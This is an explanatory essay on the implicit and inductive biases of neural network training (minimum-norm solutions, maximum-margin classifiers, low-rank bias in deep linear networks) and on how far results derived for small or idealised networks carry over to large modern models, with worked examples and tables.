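# Do inductive biases derived for small neural networks hold in very large ones?

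## What an inductive bias is and what it means to derive one

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because the examples alone don't determine how to handle a new case. Mathematicians have derived the exact bias of certain artificial neural networks that are small, shallow, linear or infinitely wide. Current image and language systems use deep, nonlinear and very large networks, and researchers only partly know how much of the exact theory holds for them.

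### Networks and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the colour values of an image, passes it through a series of layers, and produces numbers as output. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections. It determines which functions the network can compute, and the weights determine which of those it does compute.

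Training data consist of inputs paired with desired outputs, and the training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent starts from initial weights, typically small random numbers, finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. In practice, people mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction at each step from a few randomly chosen examples. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because its smooth path is easier to analyse than a sequence of jumps.

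A network interpolates its training data when it fits them perfectly. Its users care about generalisation, which is its performance on examples kept out of training.

### Why fitting the data does not fix the solution

Classical statistical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on the functions a learner can choose from. If those functions are too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this cannot explain generalisation in the image classifiers of the time. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one, and trained ordinary networks without retuning anything. A small version of the Inception architecture, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy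 on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, when the labels were random, the training procedure reached functions that fit pure noise. This refutes the view that the architecture allows all sorts of functions but gradient descent only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset.

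Explicit penalties do not make the classical account work either. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 85.75% to 89.05%, a small gain compared with the gap between 85.75% and chance. Removing all such aids lowered accuracy more on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would give.

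Some networks fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can output any chosen value for each of *n* inputs of *d* numbers. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so *n* is 60,000 and *d* is 3,072. A network with 123,072 weights can therefore label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, and it would have the same training accuracy as a network that labels both sets correctly.

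*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short version of the no-free-lunch theorem. It assumes a finite set of inputs and *k* possible labels, with every function from inputs to labels equally likely to be the true one. Any learner that is given the correct labels of some inputs will then mislabel, on average, a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of the rest, the same as random guessing. For example, with four inputs and two labels there are 16 possible functions. Once the labels of three inputs are known, two functions remain, and they disagree about the fourth input, so any answer the learner gives is right for only one of them.

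The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter remark that, on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as probable for tomorrow. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption against data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost all strings drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real label sets, however, compress well. Using trained networks as the compressors, on image sets and on tables of unrelated data, Goldblum and colleagues could reject uniformly random labelling with extremely high confidence. The theorem therefore doesn't make learning hopeless, but it does mean that a learner's success depends on a match between its bias and the data people actually have, and that calling a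 bias good without mentioning any data is meaningless.

### One derivation in full

The smallest network that shows an inductive bias has two weights and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. If its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with desired output y = 5, a perfect fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weight pairs that satisfy this equation form a line, which includes (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). These four pairs all give 5 on the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) they give 5, 3, 1 and −1.

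The loss is ½r², where r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 is the error, and its gradient is r × (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent, whatever the step size, therefore changes the weights by a multiple of the input, (1, 2). If the weights start at (0, 0), they always have the form (c, 2c), and they fit only when c + 4c = 5, so c = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and the error halves each time. The weights converge to (1, 2) for any positive step size below 0.4. Gradient flow follows the same line, with c = 1 − exp(−5t) at time t.

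The loss has no term for the size of the weights, yet (1, 2) is the smallest pair that fits. Every fit has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1). These two vectors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the fit is 5 + 5s², which is smallest when s = 0.

If training starts at (2, −1) instead, the network's output for the training input is 2 − 2 = 0, so the error is again −5, the steps are the same as before, and training ends at (2, −1) + (1, 2) = (3, 1). This also fits, but its squared length is 10, compared with 5 for the smallest fit. Gradient descent has found the fit nearest to its starting point, which is the smallest fit when training starts at zero. Training doesn't change the part of the initial weights that lies along (2, −1), because the one example has no component in that direction.

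The same argument works for any number of examples. Each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the total change is also such a combination, and only one change of that form produces a perfect fit. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) states the general result that if gradient descent on a linear model reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the initial weights in Euclidean distance, regardless of the step sizes and of which examples each step uses. The same holds with momentum, a common variant that carries part of each step into the next, if the weights start at zero.

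Most derived biases have this form: a set of assumptions (here a linear model, a loss that is least at a finite output, and training that succeeds), a training rule, and a quantity that training minimises among the solutions that fit the data perfectly. This preference is an implicit bias, which is one part of the inductive bias, because it comes from the training procedure and not from a penalty in the loss.

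A derivation of this kind identifies the solution that training finds, but it doesn't show that the solution generalises. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the minimum-norm solution of a linear problem and got a test error of 1.2%. The norm, which is the length of the weight vector, was about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. Each solution had the smallest norm possible for its own version of the inputs, yet the one with the larger norm generalised better. Classical theory has theorems that connect the limited capacity of a class of functions to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for properties of a single function, such as a low norm, and they argue that calling such a property "simplicity" hides this gap. That seems right, and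 it is a reason to treat the question of which solution training finds separately from the question of why that solution generalises.

### Where the bias comes from

The two-weight network also shows how many separate choices affect a bias. Each row of the table keeps the same single example and changes one thing about the set-up. In every row, the network ends up fitting the example perfectly or arbitrarily closely.

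| Set-up | Final weights | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Different initialisation: start at (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Different optimiser: change only the weight with the steepest slope | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Explicit penalty: add a tiny multiple of \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| to the loss | close to (0, 2.5) | about 0 |
| Different architecture: replace each weight by the square of an adjustable number that starts at 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

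The last row may be the least expected, since squaring the adjustable numbers only removes the functions with negative weights from those the network can compute. But under gradient flow, each adjustable number now grows at a rate proportional to its own size as well as to its input. The second number has the larger input, so it outgrows the first exponentially and accounts for nearly all of the fit.

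Unlike these choices, the data determine which weights fit, and the bias selects only among those weights. If we add a second example, input (2, −1) with desired output 0, then (1, 2) becomes the only perfect fit, leaving the bias no alternatives to select from.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved that a linear network's architecture affects which classifier gradient descent finds. They compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, whose layers slide a shared set of weights across the input. Without nonlinearities, both can compute exactly the linear functions, and both train on the same loss. Gradient descent on the fully connected network tends to the same classifier at every depth. On the convolutional network it favours classifiers built from few frequencies, and this bias grows stronger with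 depth. The theorems assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. For convolutional networks, they establish only that training reaches a stationary point, not necessarily the minimum, of a penalty that favours few frequencies.

Exact solutions are rare for nonlinear networks, but experimenters can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser by studying untrained networks. Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, which gradient descent cannot have caused. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew weights at random until a draw fit the training set, then compared the resulting networks with ones trained by SGD. The trained networks generalised better. Extra depth hurt both kinds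 alike, so Peleg and Hein attribute that harm mainly to the architecture. Extra width did not harm the random networks and clearly improved the trained ones, and they credit that improvement to SGD.

Drawing weights at random until they fit the data is impractical for all but tiny data sets, and these experiments used at most 32 examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of all possible weight settings reach a given training and test accuracy. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and were trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. The advantage of gradient training over random fits generally shrank as the training set grew. The networks are small and unusual, so the exact figures should not be generalised. Still, the shares of the bias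 due to the optimiser and the architecture changed with the amount of data, even within this narrow range, which makes it hard to credit either one with a fixed share.

### What it would mean for a result to transfer

The claim that a result about small networks holds in large ones can be stronger or weaker. The strongest version is that the same formula holds. For the minimum-norm result, this would mean that a large trained network is the one nearest to its initial weights among all those that fit the training data perfectly, so one could calculate the outcome in advance and check it against the trained network.

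A weaker claim is that the same mechanism operates in the large network. Its weights would move mainly in directions spanned by the training inputs and keep their initial values in other directions, but other effects would also shape the weights, so the formula would predict their final values incorrectly. Supporting this claim requires an intervention, such as changing the starting weights and checking whether the final network shifts as the mechanism implies.

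The weakest claim is that large networks show the same tendency. They might end up with smaller weights than many other solutions that fit the data, perhaps for the derived reason or perhaps because training used weight decay. Observation alone can establish this claim, so it is the easiest to support and the least useful for prediction.

Theorists often aim for the middle grade. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and value solvable models because "they reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for" in realistic systems.

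Modern systems often have about a million times as many weights as Pakman and colleagues' biggest network, which had 151,862 weights and was trained on at most 600 images. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. Simon and colleagues describe modern systems as regularly having hundreds of billions of weights and training on trillions of tokens, the word fragments into which text is cut.

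Counting weights also understates the difference, because many theorems restrict the kind of network and the kind of training but not the size. Gunasekar and colleagues' results, for example, hold at any depth. A large language model typically sees each piece of its training text about once and never fits it perfectly, so a rule for choosing among perfect fits does not directly apply to it.

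## Maximum-margin classifiers: from linear models to deep networks

The minimum-norm result depends on a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite output, but classifiers usually train on losses that have no minimum. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a network outputs one number whose sign is its prediction. The label times the output is the example's score, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), keeps falling toward zero as the score rises but never reaches it. Most image classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to many classes and behaves the same way.

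If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles every score and lowers the loss further. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit. The classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, because their length doesn't affect the sign of the output.

### Why gradient descent finds the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, derived that direction for linear classifiers on separable data, which some linear classifier labels without error. It is the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest training score divided by the length of the weight vector, which equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The support vector machine, an older method, finds the same classifier by maximising the margin explicitly.

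For example, suppose a linear classifier has two weights and must classify two examples, A = (1, 2) and B = (4, 1), both labeled +1. The weights (1, 2) give scores of 5 and 6. Dividing the smaller score by the length of the weight vector gives a margin of 5/√5, or about 2.24, which is the largest possible.

For large scores, the logistic loss is almost the same as exp(−score), which is easier to work with. Under this loss, each example pulls the weights along its own input with strength exp(−score). If the weights start at zero, both examples pull with equal strength, so the first step points along A + B = (5, 3), which is 32° away from (1, 2). As the weights grow, B's score rises further above A's. When A's score is 50 and B's is 60, B's pull is about 22,000 times weaker than A's. Solving the gradient flow exactly shows that B's pulls add up to at most 0.226 × B, while A's total grows without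 limit. The direction of the weights therefore approaches that of A, (1, 2).

In larger datasets, several examples can tie for the smallest score, and the limit is then a weighted sum of these "support vectors". The starting weights contribute only a finite amount to a sum that grows forever, so, unlike with the squared loss, they don't affect the limit. The step size doesn't affect it either, if it is small enough for training to converge.

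The weights grow very slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved that after *t* steps the weights equal log *t* times a fixed maximum-margin vector, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm appears because a score of log *t* produces a pull of exp(−log *t*) = 1/*t*, and pulls of that size add up to about log *t* over *t* steps. Since the remainder stays bounded while the weights grow, the error in direction shrinks like 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log *t* and so only halves this error, and halving it again takes a trillion steps in total.

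In the example with A and B, the weights are 9.5° from the maximum-margin direction at time 1,000, 5.7° at time one million and 3.1° at time one trillion. Between time 1,000 and time one million, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the angle doesn't quite halve because the remainder is still changing. Convergence is slow mostly because the gradient shrinks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the rate from 1/log *t* to log *t*/√*t*.

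Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 without weight decay. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this, since the network's remaining wrong answers get higher confidence as its weights grow. They therefore advise against using the held-out loss to decide when to stop training. But the gain in accuracy is tiny, and they tracked the size of the last layer's weights, not the margin itself. The experiment therefore supports only the weakest kind of transfer to deep networks, a similar tendency.

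### How architecture changes the margin

Gunasekar and colleagues found that fully connected linear networks with a single output reach the ordinary maximum-margin classifier at every depth. In a linear convolutional network of depth L, an ℓ_{2/L} penalty on the classifier's frequencies replaces the penalty on its length.

Both results follow from finding the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can represent a given linear classifier β. For a fully connected network with L layers, Gunasekar and colleagues calculate that this minimum is L‖β‖^{2/L}, where ‖β‖ is the Euclidean norm of β. The minimum increases with ‖β‖ at any depth, so the classifier with the smallest norm always requires the smallest sum of squared weights.

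In a convolutional network, the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, turns each convolution into a multiplication. The strength of each frequency in the final classifier is then a product of L numbers, one per layer. For a product of size *b*, the sum of the squares of these numbers is smallest when each has size b^{1/L}, which gives L × b^{2/L}. Adding these minimum values over all frequencies gives the classifier's penalty. A classifier with one frequency of strength 1 has the same Euclidean length as one with two frequencies of strength 0.71, but the second has a penalty 1.41 times as large with two layers and 1.68 times as large with four. The bias toward few frequencies therefore strengthens with depth.

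This calculation assumes filters as wide as the input, whereas practical networks use much narrower ones. Gunasekar and colleagues expect a related, but not identical, bias in networks with narrow filters, nonlinearities and several filters side by side. Even fully connected networks no longer maximize the ordinary margin when they have several outputs, because their bias then involves the singular values of a matrix.

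### Deep nonlinear networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*. Deep ReLU networks are homogeneous if their units don't add constants to their sums. For example, doubling every weight of a three-layer network like this multiplies its output by eight. The normalised margin is therefore the smallest score divided by the *L*th power of the weight vector's length, where *L* is the number of layers.

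Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Lyu and Li prove this by splitting the movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. Lengthening doesn't lower the smoothed margin, and any turning raises it. The smoothed margin approaches the exact one as the weights grow. The proof covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, but it covers ordinary gradient descent only for smoother networks.

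The theorem shows only that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, point) of the margin problem, where no small change in direction improves the margin to first order. Every such point has the best margin in a linear classifier, but it may not in a deep network. For example, suppose a network computes u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ and trains on the input (1, 2) with label +1. If u₂ starts at exactly zero, its gradient is always zero, so it never changes. Training then ends in the direction (1, 0), whose margin is 1, while the direction (0, 1) has a margin of 2. This starting point is contrived, but the general theorem can't rule out such outcomes. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves for one two-layer case that the stationary point is at least a local optimum.

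In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin of a convolutional network kept increasing after the network had fitted the data, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 and the training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is less than the smallest positive number that standard double precision can represent, about 10⁻³²⁴. The margin also rose in networks with added constants, which the theorem doesn't cover, and longer training made the networks more robust to small changes in the images.

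*Position* (2026) proposes looking for the same mechanism in more complex models by tracking two quantities after training error reaches zero. The normalised margin of the last layer's features should keep rising, and the final classifier should turn towards the maximum-margin solution for those features. The second measurement is more informative because weights can grow for many reasons. However, agreement in the last layer would not explain how training produced the features.

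Most modern networks are not homogeneous. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which mixes terms that scale differently, and smooth activation functions such as GELU don't scale exactly with their input. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that margins still grow under two conditions.

Near-homogeneity requires the network to behave like a homogeneous one when its weights are large. If its main part grows like the norm of the weights to the power M, the remaining terms may grow at most like the power M − 1. Strong separability requires training to reach a loss so low that these remaining terms can no longer affect the outcome. The larger the terms are, the lower this loss must be, and it shrinks exponentially with their size. Under these conditions, a slightly modified margin rises steadily and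 the weights converge in direction. With an additional smoothness condition, the limit is again a stationary point, but of the margin problem for the homogeneous part alone.

One of Cai and colleagues' examples shows why classifying everything correctly is no longer enough. In its cubic version, a network with a single weight *w* outputs w³ + 3w² and is trained on one example with label +1. At w = −1 the output is 2, so the example is classified correctly. Gradient flow then moves the weight to −2, where the output has a local peak of 4, and stops. The loss levels off at exp(−4), or about 0.018. From any positive start, the strong condition holds and the weight grows forever.

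Cai and colleagues show that a suitable setting of the weights exists whenever the homogeneous part can separate the data, but their proof that training reaches such a setting covers only a particular two-layer network. Their near-homogeneity condition covers several components of large models, including residual connections and the SwiGLU activation. It excludes two components of standard transformers, the networks behind most language models: normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, and softmax attention, which computes how much each token's representation draws on the others.

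### Adam, Muon and other optimisers

Gradient descent favours the ordinary margin because its steps go in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring step size differently changes that direction, and so changes which margin the method favours. Soudry and colleagues report that *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* derived the limit direction for this family of methods. Each method maximises the smallest score for weights of a fixed size, where size is measured the same way for the weights as for the steps.

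Adam, a standard optimiser for transformers, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If both use only the current gradient, just its sign remains, so every weight moves by the same amount. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the averaged gradient matrix and sets all its singular values, which are its stretching factors in different directions, to roughly one. If Muon also uses only the current gradient, this gives the steepest descent among steps with the same largest singular value. The table applies these idealised rules to the inputs A = (1, 2) and B = (4, 1).

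| Training rule | Size held fixed in the margin | Limit direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (1, 2) |
| Small changes to one weight at a time, always the steepest | Sum of absolute weights | (1, 3) |
| Adam without memory | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) |
| Muon without memory | Largest singular value | (1, 2) |

Muon matches gradient descent here only because a single row of weights has just one singular value. If the gradient were a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1, gradient descent would move the weights thirty times as far in the first singular direction as in the second, but Muon would move them equally far in both.

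These differences can change predictions. All four directions classify A and B correctly, but for the new input (−3, 2), the direction (1, 2) gives +1 and the direction (1, 1) gives −1.

Real optimisers are less predictable than these idealisations. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million epochs on a small two-dimensional dataset, and it did not converge to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. They also report that the limit of AdaGrad, a related method, can depend on the starting weights and step size. According to Cai and colleagues, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) extended part of the margin theory for homogeneous deep networks to the steepest-descent family. So we can't assume that a margin theorem for plain gradient descent describes a network trained with Adam or Muon, even if the architecture meets every other condition.

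### Margins and learning curves

All of these theorems describe the limit of training, which practical runs never reach. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, asked whether the same bias shapes training before that limit. They began with a perceptron, a linear classifier, learning from random inputs labelled by a second "teacher" perceptron. For each fixed length of the learner's weight vector, they calculated the error of the best-fitting weights using the replica method, a semi-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

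At very small lengths, the solution is the Hebb rule, which adds up all the training inputs with equal weight, as the first step in the A and B example did. At very large lengths, it is the maximum-margin classifier. Error on new inputs is lowest at a length between these extremes, where it matches that of the best possible predictor. A perceptron trained in the ordinary way, with its weights free to grow, roughly follows this calculated curve. So even when no examples are mislabelled, training all the way to the maximum margin goes past the solution with the lowest error.

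The calculation gives two laws for large training sets. First, early in training, the error falls as a power of the weight length, with exponent 1/2, and the curve is the same for every training-set size once each error is divided by the Hebb rule's error. Second, the weight length that minimizes the error grows in proportion to the number of training examples. In simulations with freely growing weights, the fitted exponents were 0.49 and 0.96, close to the calculated 1/2 and 1. The squared loss did not produce these laws.

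D'Amico and colleagues then trained a simple convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with residual connections) and a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, using up to 48,000 images. They replaced the weight length with "spectral complexity", the product of all the layers' largest singular values, corrected for how many directions each layer uses. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the early parts of the curves again coincided for different training-set sizes, and the best norm again grew as a power of the number of images. The product of the two exponents predicts how fast the lowest error falls as images are added.

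| Network on CIFAR10 | Exponent of early error | Exponent of best norm | Their product | Measured fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ResNet | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Vision transformer | 0.012 | 18.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The products agree well with the measured values and the law keeps its form, but the individual exponents don't carry over from the perceptron. For the vision transformer, one is about forty times smaller than the perceptron's and the other about eighteen times larger. The agreement of the products is weaker evidence than it may look, because the product must match the measured exponent by algebra when the curves for different training-set sizes coincide after rescaling, as they do here. The four other norms that D'Amico and colleagues tried gave products that disagreed with the measurements. In their tests with weight decay, one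 ResNet had a predicted exponent of 0.27 and a measured one of 0.53. They describe these values as compatible, although the gap is almost three times the estimated error.

Switching the CNN from Adam to SGD changed both exponents but left their product about the same. Since the two optimisers favour different margins, this suggests the product doesn't depend on which margin is favoured. The experiments tracked norms and errors, not margins, so they don't establish that margin maximisation causes the laws in deep networks.

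D'Amico and colleagues say the main shortcoming of their experiments is that they cover only image classification, and they leave language models, which need larger experiments, for later. In *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk on the work, D'Amico adds that they used only classifiers able to reach zero error on the full training set.

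### Language models and several valid next words

A language model is also a classifier, with the preceding text as its input and the possible next tokens as its classes. Its cross-entropy loss has the form that the margin theorems need, but its training data usually can't be separated. Suppose "mat" follows the same context three times in the training text and "sofa" follows it once. No weights can rank both words first. The average loss is lowest when their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, where it is 0.56 instead of zero, and the gap between their scores settles at log 3, or about 1.1.

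Now add a third word, "seven", that never follows this context. The loss keeps falling as the probability of "seven" approaches zero, so its score keeps dropping relative to the others. If training adjusts the three scores directly, starting from zero, their direction tends to (1, 1, −2). The growing part of the scores is equal for "mat" and "sofa", although one is three times as common as the other. Their relative frequency affects only the part that stays finite.

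The same split occurs in a linear model with fixed features for each context if two conditions hold. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the observed proportions after every context, and the weights must be able to grow in a direction that lowers the probability of every unobserved word without changing those proportions. Gradient descent then fits the proportions with a finite component of the weights, while the growing component maximises a margin between words that did and did not occur. Soudry and colleagues note that Ji and Telgarsky (2018) had already analysed linear classifiers whose weights grow without limit even though the data can't be separated.

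In next-word prediction, the margin determines how a model rules words out, but not the probabilities of the words that remain. Users mostly care about those probabilities. Maximising the margin to the limit would even be harmful, because the model would rule out words that never followed a context in the training text but may well follow it in new text.

Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, so most appear in the training data with only one continuation, and a large enough network could in principle fit them all. But Lyu and Li's theorem applies only once the loss summed over all training examples is below log 2. For a trillion tokens, this means an average loss below 7 × 10⁻¹³ per token, and one-pass training stops far above that.

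Weight decay, which is common in language-model training, violates another assumption of the theory by keeping the weights from growing forever. Soudry and colleagues point out that with a penalty of fixed strength, the best weights are generally not a maximum-margin solution. The theory fits better when someone trains a language model for many passes on a small labelled set, for example to detect spam, because the model can reach zero training error. Even then, softmax attention and normalisation layers do not meet Cai and colleagues' conditions.

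## Low-rank solutions: from deep linear networks to nonlinear ones

A linear network with several outputs multiplies its input by a matrix, and the inductive bias of training affects that matrix's singular values. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-1 matrix, however large, responds to only one pattern in its input and outputs only multiples of one pattern. In linear networks with two or more layers, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to produce a low-rank matrix, and theorists can explain this in detail. For nonlinear networks, they have proved that the bias toward low rank holds in some cases and fails in others.

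### Why strong components come first

A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. With two layers, its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. The single matrix W₂W₁ computes the same function, so the extra layer doesn't let the network represent anything new. It does change training, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. If both layers start at zero, their weights never change, and if both start small, training is slow at first and then speeds up.

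Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this process for the squared loss and gradient flow. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. This matrix splits into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength *s*, its singular value. If the initial weights are aligned with these patterns, each component evolves independently, like a network with one weight *a* in the first layer and one weight *b* in the second.

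The tiny network has learned a strength of u = ab so far, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow changes *a* at the rate b(s − ab)/τ and *b* at the rate a(s − ab)/τ, where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. If *a* and *b* start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so stronger components grow faster. It reaches half of s at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1), where u₀ is its starting value. From u₀ = 0.001, a component with s = 4 reaches the halfway point at about 1.04τ, when a component with s = 1 has only reached 0.008. The weaker component takes until about 3.45τ to get halfway. The order of learning comes entirely from multiplying two layers, since in a one-layer network the equation is du/dt = (s − u)/τ and both components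 would be halfway at about 0.69τ.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, even though their initial weights weren't aligned with the components. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity, which limits each unit's output to between −1 and 1, also followed the curves reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

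In this example the data determine the whole matrix, and a wide enough network eventually learns all of it, so the order in which it learns the components does not show that training favors some perfect fits over others. If training stops at 2τ, however, the two components are 4.00 and 0.05, and the network is close to rank 1. The network can also still be low-rank at the end of training if the data leave part of the matrix undetermined.

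### Nuclear norm or rank?

Matrix completion is the standard problem of this kind. Some entries of a matrix are known, such as viewers' ratings of films, and the task is to predict the others. The known entries are the training data and the unknown ones the test data. Fitting the known entries with a product W₂W₁ amounts to training a two-layer linear network. If the layers are as wide as the matrix, the product can have any rank, so the architecture doesn't rule out any completion.

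Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) found in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent recovers low-rank matrices even when the factorisation does not limit the rank. In one experiment, they took a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, with up to 1,275 distinct entries, and measured 300 random weighted sums of its entries. With small steps and initial weights near zero, gradient descent on a full-width factorisation reconstructed the matrix well. The reconstruction's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, was also close to the smallest possible for a matrix that fits the measurements.

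Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, in general, if the end point of gradient flow approaches a limit that fits the data perfectly as one shrinks any full-rank starting matrix towards zero, that limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all perfect fits. They proved this only when the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. If those matrices are all diagonal, the problem reduces to a linear model with squared weights. The two-weight network with squared weights was an example, and it ended near (0, 2.5), the fit with the smallest sum of weights.

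In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from few known entries, and found that networks with three or four layers did much better than those with two. This was a reason for doubt, because they had also extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, which suggested that depth shouldn't matter.

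They then compared the networks' solutions with the smallest-nuclear-norm solution. When many entries were known, both matched the true matrix, so those cases couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. When few were known, the networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the smallest-nuclear-norm solution. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that roughly counts the singular values large enough to matter. It is 2 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, and about 1.06 for one with 10 and 0.1.

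Arora and colleagues traced the effect of depth to how fast singular values change. In a network with N layers, a singular value changes at a speed proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. Suppose the loss gradient is equally strong for two singular values, 0.1 and 0.01. With one layer, they change equally fast. With two layers, the larger one changes 10 times as fast, so the ratio between them stays at 10. With three layers it changes about 22 times as fast, and with four about 32 times, so the ratio grows. The derivation assumes gradient flow and layers that are balanced in size at initialization. Initial weights near zero approximately satisfy the balance condition.

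Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a 2 × 2 matrix completion problem in which lowering the rank conflicts with lowering any norm. The entries on one diagonal are x and 0, the other two are both 1, and only x is unknown. Every exact completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. The table shows what happens as x grows.

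| Unknown entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
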